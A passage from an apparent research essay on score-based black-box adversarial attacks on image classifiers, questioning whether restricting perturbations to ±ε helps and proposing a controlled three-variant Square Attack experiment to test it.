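No later study appears to have taken a strong attack and changed only the perturbation values it may use. The usual categories don't isolate the effect of using corners either. *BlackboxBench* groups SignHunter with interior attacks. In 2026 Javeri and colleagues still divided score-based attacks into gradient estimation and random search, and random search can use either corners or interior points.

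Newer papers still justify the restriction by noting that other attacks often end at plus or minus ε. Liu and colleagues make this argument for label-only searches. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that 70.43 per cent of the perturbation values in 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack were at plus or minus ε, which they take as support for trying only those two values.

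By the same figure, nearly 30 per cent of the values were below the limit. For a CIFAR-10 image, that would be about 900 of the 3,072 values. Some may belong to pixels clipped at black or white, but the count doesn't show whether the examples would still work with every value moved to the limit. GreedyPixel's results can't show how much of the saving comes from the corners, because the method also uses a substitute model to decide which pixels to try first.

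RIBA, the interior search from 2026, is closer to a useful comparison. Its mixed results against Square Attack suggest that an attack can be competitive without restricting its search to corners. But RIBA also learns a predictor during the attack, so its results don't show what Square Attack would lose or gain by searching the interior.

Square Attack would be a good basis for the missing experiment. One version would keep drawing +ε or −ε for each colour, and a second would draw uniformly between those limits. Since the second would also make smaller changes on average, a third should draw plus or minus ε/√3, which matches the root-mean-square size of the second version's values. All three would use the same starting pattern, squares, schedule and images. Comparing the first and third would show the effect of size, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of letting values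 vary.
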